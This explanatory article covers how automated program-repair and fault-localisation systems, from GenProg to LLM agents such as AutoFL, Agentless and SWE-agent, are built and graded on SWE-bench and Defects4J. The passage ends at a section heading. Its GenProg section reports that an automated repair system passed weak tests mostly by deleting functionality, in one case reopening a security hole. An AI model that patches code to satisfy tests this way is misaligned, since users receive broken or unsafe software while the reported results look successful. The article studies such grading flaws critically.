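# Language-model agents that find and repair software faults: the benchmarks and how they are graded

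## How a repair task is built and graded

Automated program repair aims to correct faults in software without a human writing the correction. A fault, or bug, is a mistake in the code that makes a program crash or give a wrong result. Repair has two parts, fault localisation and editing the code. Fault localisation means identifying the files, functions or lines responsible for a failure. A function is a named block of code that takes an input and returns a result; in Java it is usually called a method. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, cite research estimating that finding the fault takes more than half of all debugging time.

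Many current systems leave both parts to an agent, which is a language model working in a loop. The model issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, receives the output, and uses it to choose the next command. A language model by itself only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the prompt and the loop. The full record of one agent's steps on one task is called a trajectory.

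Researchers compare agents by giving them all the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many each agent completes successfully. Reading every proposed fix by hand would take too long, so they almost always judge fixes by running tests. How much a benchmark score can be trusted therefore depends on how reliably those tests show whether a fix is correct.

### The parts of a task

A repository is a project's folder of code together with the history of every change to it. Many open-source projects keep theirs on the website GitHub, where anyone can file an issue to report a bug or ask for a new feature. To address the issue, a developer edits the code and submits the edits as a pull request. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the pull request, and the edits become part of the project.

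A set of edits to a repository is a patch. Its usual written form is a diff, a text that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the manual of a widely used benchmark, contains a sample patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Apart from the lines that identify the file and the place in it, this is the whole change:

```diff
-         ValueError)):
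+         ValueError, AttributeError)):
```

It adds one item to a list of error types. Everything else in the library stays as it was.

A unit test is a few lines of code that run one piece of a program on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. The test fails if the two differ or the program crashes. Developers keep their tests in the repository and rerun them after each change, because an edit in one place can easily break something elsewhere. A failing test shows that something is wrong but may not show where, because the crash can occur far from the line that caused it.

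### From a merged pull request to a task

A pull request that closes an issue and adds tests can be turned into a repair task. The issue states the problem, the code change serves as a reference solution, and the tests can check other solutions. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for making such tasks in bulk. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, call the resulting benchmark the most popular in program repair.

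Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, whose text linked them to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and that edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. This left 11,407 candidates.

A script then split each developer's edits. Edits to test files became the task's tests, and all other edits became the reference patch, also called the gold patch, which serves as the answer key. The team restored the code to the commit, or saved state, from which the developer had started, so that the bug was present again. The problem statement consisted of the issue's title and text, plus any comments older than the developer's first commit. The team left out later comments because they might have given the solution away.

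The team then installed the old version of each candidate's project, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the reference patch. A test that fails before the patch and passes after it is a fail-to-pass test, and represents the problem in the issue. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, and is used to catch new breakage. The team removed candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install or run. The remaining 2,294 make up SWE-bench. They are spread unevenly across projects, with 850 from Django, a framework for building websites, and 11 from Flask, a smaller one.

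Jimenez and colleagues also tried to remove tasks that were unfair because passing the tests required guessing a name. If the developers' fix introduces a new function and the new tests call it, for example, a solution can pass only by using the same name. Before the fix is applied, such a test typically stops with an ImportError or an AttributeError, which Python raises when it cannot find a name. The team therefore deleted every task with one of these errors in its pre-fix test log.

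In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the repository holds almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. The reference patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function. There are 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so only one test checks whether the reported problem is fixed. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original pull request edited. The grader therefore misses damage to features whose tests are in other files.

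### The grading rule

The agent receives the rolled-back repository and the problem statement, but not the new tests. Older program-repair benchmarks, such as the Java bug collection Defects4J, provide a test that exposes the bug. Martinez and Franch consider the SWE-bench arrangement closer to ordinary practice, since developers rarely have such a test when a user reports a problem. An agent can write its own test, but it has to work out the correct behaviour from the issue and the code.

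Once the agent has handed in its patch, the grading program, or harness, does the following:

1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs the project.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch is malformed, the harness tries to mend the formatting and applies it again.
4. It runs the test files and reads from the log whether each test passed.

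In 2023, SWE-bench tested patches in a Python environment that its team had built for each release of each project. It switched to containers in June 2024, according to its change log. A container is a sealed package that holds a program and the exact versions of all the other software it needs, so a patch is tested under the same conditions on any computer. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers: general language tools, the repository's dependencies, and the setup for the individual task.

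A task counts as resolved only if all of its fail-to-pass tests and all of its pass-to-pass tests pass. Write *F* and *P* for these two sets of tests and *p* for the agent's patch:

resolved(*p*) = 1 if every test in *F* ∪ *P* passes with *p* in place, and 0 otherwise.

Each task scores either one or zero, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch that the harness cannot apply scores zero. Tests that fail even with the reference patch applied do not affect the task's score.

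A task can score zero for different reasons. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish patches that fix the bug but break something else, patches that pass only some of the fail-to-pass tests, and "no-ops", which leave the bug in place and break nothing. Among the patches that applied but did not resolve their task, most passed no fail-to-pass tests, and 60 to 70% of those were no-ops. A task can also score zero for reasons unrelated to the code. The *Evaluation Guide* lists containers that did not start and runs that timed out among the usual causes of an "error", and a task with an error still counts in the total.

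In the first tests, by Jimenez and colleagues, a keyword search picked out files that resembled the issue, and the model received them in one prompt and had to write the patch in a single attempt, rather than working as an agent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks, or 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the reference patch edits. Part of the difficulty was formatting, since the harness could apply only 43% of the patches that Claude 2 wrote after the keyword search. By September 2025, the best entry on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened, resolved 76.8%, according to Martinez and Franch.

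Scores of this kind are usually pass@1, the share of tasks resolved with a single attempt at each. Reports should state the number of attempts because a model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic runs several trials of each task for this reason. Some scaffolds also generate several patches and submit the one that looks best. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score, which is closer to what users of a coding tool experience.

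A score can also be too high because the model saw the benchmark's tasks or answers in training, which is called contamination. This is a risk for SWE-bench because every task comes from a public repository that also contains the fix. Jimenez and colleagues compared results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones, again giving the models the right files. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and they found the small gap reassuring. But the models resolved so few tasks in either group that the comparison could have missed a good deal of memorisation.

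### An invented task

Even with no contamination and a perfectly reliable container, the grading rule can give the wrong verdict. Take a small file called `dates.py`:

```python
def february_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

The expression `year % 4` is the remainder after division by 4, so the function returns 29 whenever 4 divides the year. A user files an issue because the function gives 29 days for February 1900. That year was not a leap year, since a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. The developers fix the bug by moving the rule into a new function.

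```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def february_days(year):
    return 29 if is_leap(year) else 28
```

They also add a test for the year 1900, next to an older test for 2024:

```python
def test_century():              # fail-to-pass
    assert not dates.is_leap(1900)

def test_ordinary_leap_year():   # pass-to-pass
    assert dates.february_days(2024) == 29
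```

Suppose an agent hits on the same design but forgets about the number 400:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

Both tests pass, so the task counts as resolved. But the patch that removed the old bug also introduced a new one, which the tests miss because neither involves the year 2000. The program now returns 28 days for February 2000, while the original code correctly returned 29.

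Another agent implements the developers' rule but names the new function `leap_year`. Its `february_days` is correct for every year, but the task still counts as unresolved because `test_century` calls `is_leap`, which the agent's code doesn't define.

| Patch | Feb. 1900 | Feb. 2000 | Feb. 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original code) | 29 (wrong) | 29 | 29 | Unresolved |
| Developers' fix | 28 | 29 | 29 | Resolved |
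| Rule without the 400 | 28 | 28 (wrong) | 29 | Resolved |
| Full rule, named `leap_year` | 28 | 29 | 29 | Unresolved |

A plausible patch is one that passes the grading tests, whether or not it is correct. The patch without the 400 is a false accept, an incorrect patch that the grader passes. The `leap_year` patch is a false reject, a correct patch that the grader fails. Passing shows only that the program gives the expected results on the tested inputs. If the test setup worked, a failure shows that the program doesn't do what the developers' tests expect, but those tests may check for more than the issue mentions.

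The filter in SWE-bench would have removed this invented task, since the first run of `test_century` ends in an AttributeError. But tests can also depend on arbitrary choices other than names, which a search for missing names cannot catch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a real task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which the issue reports that the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature is due to be removed, in the developers' exact wording. The issue does not mention a warning, and the developers chose the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see.

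### GenProg and the patches that deleted code

False accepts were a problem in program repair long before language models. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) defined a repair as a patch that makes a program pass a set of tests. The system took a faulty C program, at least one "negative" test that failed because of the bug, and several "positive" tests that passed and represented behaviour to preserve. These two kinds of test correspond closely to the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests of SWE-bench.

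GenProg searched for repairs using a process modelled on biological evolution. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, evaluated a version that first recorded which statements each test executed. GenProg gave a weight of 1.0 to statements that only failing tests executed, 0.1 to those that passing tests also executed, and 0 to those that no test executed. It then generated random patches, concentrating the edits on the heavily weighted statements. An edit could delete a statement, or insert or substitute a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a program that mishandles a case in one place often handles it correctly in another. GenProg kept the patches that did best on the tests, exchanged edits between them and mutated them again. The search stopped when a patch passed every test or time ran out.

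The inventors knew that such a search could produce a bad repair that passes the tests. In the 2012 paper's example, a malicious request can crash a web server. A version that ignores all requests no longer crashes, so it passes the test for the bug. To guard against such repairs, they added ordinary tests, such as one that fetches a page and compares it with the expected text. On a benchmark of 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, with 10,193 tests in total, GenProg repaired 55 bugs at an average cost of $7.32.

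In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) retested the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 were plausible. The other 304 failed tests that GenProg's grader had recorded as passed. Many of the test scripts checked only whether the program ended without signalling an error and ignored its output. For the programming language PHP, the grader ran the test script itself on the patched copy, so a patch that crashed the script could be recorded as a success.

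After the grading was corrected, 18 of the 105 bugs had a plausible patch. Qi and colleagues then examined each of these patches and wrote a new test to expose each incorrect one that had passed the old tests. GenProg had found a correct patch for 2 of the bugs.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed or disabled a single piece of the program. Typically, a test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test exercised, and the patch removed the feature. One patch to libtiff, an image library, removed a faulty safety check and so reopened a hole that could let an attacker run their own code. To see how little the evolutionary search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for 3, slightly more than GenProg in both cases.

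Qi and colleagues argue that thin test coverage may be good enough for people who understand the program and want it to work, but becomes a problem when an automatic system has nothing else to guide it. An agent on SWE-bench is in a better position than GenProg was, because it has a description of the bug and cannot use the grading tests, which it never receives, to guide its patch. But the benchmark still grades that patch with the same sort of tests, which developers wrote with their own fix in mind.

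Better tests did not lead GenProg to more correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the grading scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that the edits GenProg could make rarely included a correct patch. A later system could make edits that correctly patched 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches.

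## Finding a fault from a failing test: AutoFL and its successors on Defects4J

GenProg chose where to edit by a rough rule, giving the most weight to statements that only failing tests had run. Researchers also study this choice, called fault localisation, without producing a patch. A localisation method receives a program with at least one failing test and returns a ranked list of places where the fault may be. The usual benchmark is Defects4J, a collection of bugs that developers found and fixed in real Java projects.

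### Defects4J and Top-N

For each bug, Defects4J provides the code before and after the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes the bug. Version 1.2.0 has 395 bugs from six projects, and version 3.0.1, which Shi and colleagues used in October 2026, has 854. The projects differ greatly in size. Cli, a library for reading command-line options, has about 4,000 lines of code and 94 tests, while Google's Closure compiler for JavaScript has about 90,000 lines and 7,911 tests.

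In most studies, the model has to name the faulty method rather than the faulty line, partly because developers in earlier surveys preferred method-level suggestions. The correct answers are the methods that the project developers' fix changed, although an edit elsewhere might also fix the bug.

The standard score, Top-N, is the number or share of bugs for which at least one faulty method is among the first N suggestions. Studies usually report Top-1, Top-3 and Top-5, since developers rarely read further down a list. The score is generous when a fix covers several places. If the developers changed three methods and the first suggestion is one of them, the bug counts as a full success under Top-1, though a programmer who looked only there would miss the other two. A stricter rule counts a bug only if the first N suggestions include every place the developers changed. *Agentic Code Reasoning*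 (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), a study from Meta, reports both scores, calling the generous one "Any" and the strict one "All".

### Ranking code by test coverage

The main approach before language models relied on coverage, a record of which parts of a program each test runs. Code that runs in failing tests and seldom in passing ones is more suspicious than code that runs in every test. The Ochiai formula turns this idea into a score for each statement or method *s*:

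score(*s*) = failed(*s*) / √(total failed × (failed(*s*) + passed(*s*)))

Here failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run *s*. The score is 1 if every failing test runs *s* and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs *s*.

An invented calendar program wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. One test, which prints the page for February 1900, fails. Three others pass. All three read a date, the second also counts the days in April, and the third also finds the date's weekday. The program checks for leap years only when it deals with February.

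| Method | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `isLeap` (faulty) | 1 | 0 | 1/√(1 × 1) = 1.00 |
| `drawPage` | 1 | 0 | 1/√(1 × 1) = 1.00 |
| `daysInMonth` | 1 | 1 | 1/√(1 × 2) = 0.71 |
| `weekday` | 1 | 1 | 1/√(1 × 2) = 0.71 |
| `readDate` | 1 | 3 | 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.50 |

The formula ranks `readDate` last but gives `isLeap` and `drawPage` the same score. With a single failing test, failed(*s*) is 1 for every method that test runs, so the score depends only on how many passing tests also run the method. With three passing tests, only four scores are possible, so if the failing test ran 100 methods, at least 25 of them would share a score. A second failing test that counted the days in February 1900 without drawing a page would break the tie between `isLeap` and `drawPage`, because `isLeap` would keep its score of 1.00 and `drawPage` would drop to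 1/√(2 × 1) = 0.71.

Real projects have many more passing tests, but these do not separate methods that always run together. Often there is no second failing test either. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Based Explainable Fault Localization* (Kang, An and Yoo, 2023) studied 798 Java and Python bugs, of which 604 had only one failing test.

Coverage is almost no help in locating some faults. In *SEMLOC*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a short function that adds a number it should subtract. Passing and failing tests run the same lines, and the result is wrong only when the inputs are large. In 185 of the 809 real Python bugs they examined, the faulty line was tied with at least half of the lines that the tests ran.

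*AGENTFL* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ochiai ranks a faulty method first for 80 of the 395 bugs in Defects4J 1.2.0 and in the top five for 196. Techniques that learn from past bugs do better. GRACE, a neural network that combines coverage with the structure of the code, ranks a faulty method first for 192.

### How AutoFL works

A language model can use information that coverage leaves out, such as the behaviour that the test expects and the purpose of each method. But a model of 2023 could not take in a whole repository. Kang and colleagues therefore built AutoFL, which lets the model look up pieces of code as it needs them. It works as follows:

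1. AutoFL runs a failing test and records which classes and methods it covers. (A class in Java is a group of related methods and data.)
2. It gives the model the test's code, the error message and the stack trace, which lists the calls in progress when the test failed. It first removes material that is unlikely to matter, such as test lines after the failure and earlier checks that passed.
3. The model can call four tools. Two list the covered classes and the covered methods within a class, and the other two return a method's code and its documentation. The limit is ten calls.
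4. The model explains how the bug came about.
5. A second prompt asks for the methods most likely to be at fault, with no further tool calls.
6. AutoFL repeats the process, five times by default, and combines the answers.

In the bug Lang-48, for example, a test expects a class called `EqualsBuilder` to treat 2.0 and 2.00 as equal when both are stored in Java's exact decimal type. The model listed the covered classes and methods, read the code of two methods, and blamed one of them, `append`, which the developers had indeed changed. Kang and colleagues report that it said `append` compared references (locations in memory) instead of values. This explanation is not quite right, because Java does compare the values but also requires the same number of decimal places.

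Language models often locate a fault correctly but explain it wrongly. Kang and colleagues checked 300 explanations for 60 bugs by hand and judged that about 20% accurately described how the bug arose. For 34 of the bugs, at least one explanation was accurate.

To turn several answers into a ranking, AutoFL gives each run one vote and splits it equally among the methods that the run names. With *R* runs, where run *k* names a set of methods *r*<sub>k</sub>, the score of a method *m* is:

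score(*m*) = (1/*R*) × the sum of 1/|*r*<sub>k</sub>| over all runs *k* that name *m*

Suppose the first of five runs returns methods A and B, the second and third return only B, the fourth returns B and C, and the fifth returns D. B scores (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.6, D scores 0.2, and A and C score 0.1 each. A ranks above C because it appeared in an earlier run. Covered methods that no run returned go at the end of the list.

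The top score is also a rough measure of confidence, because the first suggestion is more often correct when runs agree. On Defects4J, the rank correlation between the top score and whether the first suggestion was correct was 0.57.

In the original evaluation, on 353 Defects4J bugs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, AutoFL ranked a faulty method first (Top-1) for 19.7% more bugs than Ochiai. It needed no passing tests, whereas Ochiai does. Ochiai was ahead on Top-3 and Top-5, and Kang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 had trouble searching deep into a repository. With GPT-4, AutoFL led on all three scores. The tools helped, since GPT-3.5 did worse when it received only the test and the error message.

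### Different ways to narrow the search

AutoFL's model selects what to read mainly by class and method names. AutoFL's successors give the model more guidance, or filter the code before the model receives it.

SoapFL, which Qin and colleagues first released as AgentFL, replaces the free search with a fixed procedure. The model describes what the failing tests do and lists possible causes. It then picks one suspicious class from a table of names and documentation. Method documentation is often missing or misleading, so the model rewrites it using a separate prompt before shortlisting methods within that class. Finally, the model reviews the code of each shortlisted method separately and chooses one. With GPT-3.5, SoapFL ranked a faulty method first for 157 of 395 bugs. Without the initial analysis of the failure, the figure fell to 125.

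*A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM4FL, a system designed to have the model consider every covered method, even when the full list is too long for one prompt. The system sorts the methods by their Ochiai scores and splits them into groups that fit. One agent picks suspects from each group. A second reads their code and follows the calls between methods, and a third criticises the resulting ranking and drafts a fix for each candidate before settling the order. Top-1 results differed by up to 22% between two initial orderings, although the model was eventually given all the methods either way.

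*FlexFL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct use of older techniques. It builds a shortlist from coverage-based rankings, text matching and a first search by an agent. A second agent then reads the shortlisted methods and picks the most likely to be faulty. FlexFL can also start from a bug report when there is no failing test. With Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, it ranked a faulty method first for 12.3% more bugs than AutoFL did with GPT-3.5. Some of that gain may come from the bug reports, which AutoFL cannot use.

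SieveFL, which Farzandway and Ghassemi (2026), in *SieveFL*, introduced in May 2026, saves the most detailed work for last:

1. A model turns the failing test into a description of the failure.
2. A text search finds the files whose methods best match the description.
3. A filter scores each method in those files by how much of it the failing test ran and how well it matches the description, and discards the low scorers.
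4. The model judges each remaining method in a separate prompt.
5. The model ranks the methods that it found suspicious.

The filter removed 79% of the methods for an average bug and roughly halved the model's input. Top-1 stayed the same on the 383 bugs that the system completed both with and without the filter. The whole system runs on a workstation with a modest graphics card.

Two studies each compare techniques on the same bugs. Farzandway and Ghassemi used 395 bugs and took the figures for other techniques from earlier publications. Rafi and colleagues ran all three language-model systems on 675 bugs with the same model, GPT-4o mini. DepGraph is a neural network that extends GRACE with information about past code changes and calls between methods.

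| Bugs | Method | Faulty method first |
|---|---|---|
| 395 | Ochiai | 80 (20%) |
| 395 | SoapFL | 157 (40%) |
| 395 | SieveFL | 165 (42%) |
| 395 | GRACE | 192 (49%) |
| 675 | Ochiai | 121 (18%) |
| 675 | AutoFL | 275 (41%) |
| 675 | SoapFL | 311 (46%) |
| 675 | LLM4FL | 326 (48%) |
| 675 | DepGraph | 359 (53%) |

The language-model systems easily beat Ochiai but do not beat the best of the trained networks. But GRACE has an advantage because its training data includes the other bugs from the same project. This helps most on Closure, where some bugs are near-duplicates. Closure-18 and Closure-31, for example, have similar failing tests and the same faulty method. GRACE leads SieveFL by 27 bugs, and 17 of those come from Closure. Closure is also difficult for a model that hasn't seen the project's other bugs, because Closure's failing tests cover 108 classes on average, compared with about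 two in Lang.

SieveFL's lead of eight bugs over SoapFL may not be due to its filtering at all, because SieveFL used a newer model than SoapFL, which was tested with GPT-3.5.

### Reading without running

AutoFL and its successors use records of what the failing test ran. Ugare and Chandra tested how well an agent could find faults mainly by reading code. In March 2026 they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the failing test's code, the repository, and the source files of the classes the test loads. The agent received no error message or stack trace, and it could not run the repository's code or look at its history. It had to name lines rather than whole methods, which is harder than the tasks above.

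They compared two prompts. One let the agent reason freely, while the other contained a template that required it to state its premises, trace the test's path through the code, and argue whether each suspicious region could cause the failure.

The first sample consisted of 50 bugs whose relevant code was short enough to fit into a single prompt, of which 43 could be scored. A second, random sample of 100 bugs, 90 of them scorable, included many with much longer code. These are the Top-5 results:

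| Sample | Rule | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 bugs with short code | All | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| 43 bugs with short code | Any | 81.4% | 88.4% |
| 90 random bugs | All | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| 90 random bugs | Any | 65.6% | 68.9% |

Under the strict rule, the template raised the number of bugs located by five in the small sample and by four in the larger one. These gains are weak evidence that the template helps, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it slightly lowered the score on the larger sample. The scoring rule made a much bigger difference. With the template, Opus 4.5 found at least one changed place for 62 of the 90 bugs but every changed place for only 43.

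Some of the misses show that a failing test may not reveal where the fault is. In the bug Csv-12, the test calls a method that parses a file, but the fault is in a separate class that holds the format settings, and the agent kept overlooking it. Five of the 90 bugs had more than five separate changed regions, so the agent could not have covered every region with five suggestions.

### The same methods with 2026 models

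GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini are now old. Shi and colleagues reran AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL on Defects4J 3.0.1 with three 2026 models designed to be cheap to run. The table gives the number of bugs for which the first suggestion was correct.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-v4 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFL (852 bugs) | 538 (63%) | 587 (69%) | 445 (52%) |
| SoapFL (854 bugs) | 519 (61%) | 482 (56%) | 411 (48%) |
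| FlexFL (854 bugs) | 626 (73%) | 599 (70%) | 530 (62%) |

AutoFL's first answer was correct for 41% of bugs with GPT-4o mini and 63% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The two models were tested on different sets of bugs, but such a large increase is probably due more to the model than to the choice of bugs. FlexFL, which uses a shortlist from older techniques, did best with every model, so such shortlists still seem useful.

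SoapFL beat AutoFL when both used GPT-4o mini but lost to it with all three newer models. A fixed procedure may help a weak model but limit a stronger one, particularly if the procedure commits to a single class early. The reruns do not establish this, because Shi and colleagues' version of AutoFL also had a tool for reading whole files.

Even the best combination, FlexFL with GPT-5.6 Luna, listed every correct location for only 585 of the 854 bugs, and it listed no correct location for 137. These counts don't show whether a better list helps an agent write a better patch.

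### Known bugs and rewritten programs

Contamination is a risk here too, because the bugs in Defects4J and their fixes have been public for years. In Ugare and Chandra's study, the agent sometimes located the fault from the test alone, as with Closure-129, where it opened no source files. It may have memorized the bug during training, or the test may have made the location easy to guess. Xu and colleagues tried to rule out memorization by testing FlexFL on 28 recently fixed bugs that were not in Llama 3 8B's training data. They report good results, but 28 bugs are too few to show how much memorization raises scores on Defects4J.

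Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, avoided Defects4J for this reason. They took 1,307 single-file Java and Python programs, each with a written description of what it should do. They gave each program a new one-line fault, such as a loop that stops one step early or a plus sign in place of a minus, then asked ten models for the number of the faulty line.

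When a model found the fault, the team rewrote the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again, with no memory of the first attempt. The rewrites added misleading comments, gave variables misleading names, inserted code that never runs, or reordered the functions. A programmer who understood the code could ignore all of these changes. On the second attempt, the models missed the fault in 78% of cases.

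One program places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its fault, a loop that stopped one row early. The team then renamed a function and a variable and added a comment that wrongly described the code as counting queens. This time the model identified a harmless line elsewhere as the fault and did not mention the loop.

The models found the fault 20% of the time on average when code that never runs had been inserted, compared with 26% after misleading comments and 29% after misleading variable names. A fault's position in the file also mattered, even though it has little to do with how hard the fault is to understand. Of the faults that the models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last.

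These results suggest that the models relied heavily on how the code looked, but the 78% figure may overstate the problem. Some of the first successes were presumably lucky guesses, and the models could have failed on a second attempt even if the program had stayed the same. The comments and names were also deliberately misleading, unlike those in most real code.

The figure also does not carry over directly to AutoFL or FlexFL, because the models in Haroon and colleagues' study received only a program and its description, with no failing test, coverage or tools. Coverage does not depend on comments or names, and it shows which code never ran. AutoFL's tools list only methods that the failing test covered, so they would omit an unused method, but misleading comments and names inside a covered method would still reach the model.

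## Repairing a whole repository: Agentless, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent

Fault localisation produces a list of places in the code that may be faulty. On SWE-bench a system must also write the patch, and it starts from an issue instead of a failing test, so it has no record of the code that a failing test ran. Three well-known designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) fixes the order of the steps in advance. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) lets the model choose each step from a set of commands designed for it. Mini-SWE-agent, a later program from the SWE-agent team, gives the model only a shell, the text interface for typing commands to a computer.

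### One issue from the requests library

Requests is a Python library for sending requests to websites. Every request has a method, such as GET, which tells the server what to do. Python 3 distinguishes text from bytes, or raw data, and writes the bytes for GET as `b'GET'`. In one SWE-bench task, a user reports that another program passes the method to Requests as bytes. Requests then converts the method to text but includes the b and the quotation marks, so the server doesn't recognise it and returns "404 Not Found".

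The developers replaced the conversion with `to_native_string`, a helper function that the library already had:

```diff
-         method = builtin_str(method)
+         method = to_native_string(method)
```

The reference patch also removes an import that the file no longer needs. This fault is unusually easy to find, because the issue quotes the faulty line and names its file. Xia and colleagues read the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark, and found that about half identify the file to change and fewer than 10% give the exact lines.

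### Agentless: a fixed pipeline

Agentless sends the model a series of separate prompts, and ordinary code decides what comes next. On the Requests issue, it would work as follows:

1. **Files.** The model receives the issue and a tree of file names, and lists the files most likely to need changes. A second search looks for code whose meaning resembles the issue. Agentless combines the results and keeps three files, which should include `requests/sessions.py`.
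2. **Functions.** The model receives an outline of each file, with the headers of classes and functions but not their contents. It picks the ones worth reading, here the function `request`.
3. **Lines.** The model reads the chosen code and names the places to edit. Agentless asks four times and keeps the four answers separate.
4. **Patches.** For each answer, the model receives the chosen lines with ten lines of context on either side and writes ten patches, which makes 40 in total. Each patch consists of a passage to find and its replacement.
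5. **A reproduction test.** The model writes 40 versions of a test that should print "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present and "Issue resolved" if it is gone. Agentless runs them on the original code, discards those that do not print the first message, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. **Filtering.** Agentless runs the project's existing tests, leaving out any that the model expects a proper fix to change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then keeps those for which the reproduction test prints "Issue resolved". If there are none, it ignores the reproduction test.
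7. **Voting.** Agentless removes differences in comments and spacing, and submits the most common patch.

The vote compares only the text of patches, so if some patches called `to_native_string` and others decoded the bytes directly, they would split the vote even though they did the same thing.

Each narrowing step can also lose the fault. On Lite, the three chosen files included the code that the reference patch changes in 82% of tasks. This fell to 58% after the second step, and each of the four answers in the third step covered the right places in only about half of the tasks. But narrowing also cut the code in the prompt from about 3,400 lines to about 180. *PatchPilot*, a 2025 paper on another repair system, criticises the design because it cannot revise its diagnosis when every patch fails validation. The paper calls this approach "human-based planning", since people chose the sequence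 of steps.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks at an average cost of $0.70. For 126 tasks, at least one of its 40 patches would have passed the hidden tests, but for 30 of these it submitted a patch that failed.

### SWE-agent: commands made for a model

In SWE-agent, the model writes a short explanation and one command at each step. Yang and colleagues recorded a complete run on the Requests issue with GPT-4 Turbo:

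1. `find_file` located two copies of `sessions.py`. The agent ignored the one in a build folder.
2. `open` displayed the first 100 of the file's 671 lines.
3. `search_file` found `builtin_str` on lines 16 and 428.
4. `goto` moved the display to line 428, where the conversion takes place.
5. `edit` added a check before the conversion.
6. `create` and a second `edit` produced a script that sends a request with the method `b'GET'`.
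7. `python` ran the script, and the server answered with code 200, which means success.
8. `rm` deleted the script, and `submit` handed in the patch.

The agent's new code decodes the method if it consists of bytes:

```python
if isinstance(method, bytes):
    method = method.decode('ascii')
method = builtin_str(method)
```

The patch passed the hidden tests. The display in the second step had included the line that imports `to_native_string`, but the agent wrote its own version of that function. Yang and colleagues note that ignoring existing helpers can make code harder to maintain, which the tests do not measure.

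GPT-4 Turbo had a lot of trouble with ordinary shell commands. A search could return pages of irrelevant matches, and an edit could go wrong without any message. SWE-agent's search commands therefore return at most 50 results and prompt the model for a narrower query if there are more. Its `edit` command displays the changed code and rejects edits that introduce syntax errors (code that Python cannot read). To save space, the scaffold replaces all but the last five command outputs with one-line placeholders.

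With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18% of the Lite tasks, compared with 11% using only the shell. Without the special `edit` command, the score fell to 10.3%. With an alternative search tool that displayed one match at a time, the agent resolved 12%, fewer than the 15.7% it resolved with no special search tool. It tended to go through every match, using up its budget.

### mini-SWE-agent: a loop around a shell

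Mini-SWE-agent has none of these special commands. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a core loop of about 100 lines of Python. The loop runs the shell command in each of the model's replies and returns the output to the model, until the model finishes the task.

An agent could repair the Requests bug with three ordinary commands:

```bash
grep -rn "builtin_str" requests/
sed -n '418,438p' requests/sessions.py
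sed -i '428s/builtin_str/to_native_string/' requests/sessions.py
```

The first command searches the library for the name in the issue, the second prints the code around line 428, and the third replaces the function on that line. This makes the same correction as the reference patch but leaves the unused import. The third command prints nothing, so a careful agent would look at the line again and then test the change. SWE-agent displays the edited code automatically, while mini-SWE-agent shows it only if the model issues a command to print it.

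### When reproducing the bug helps

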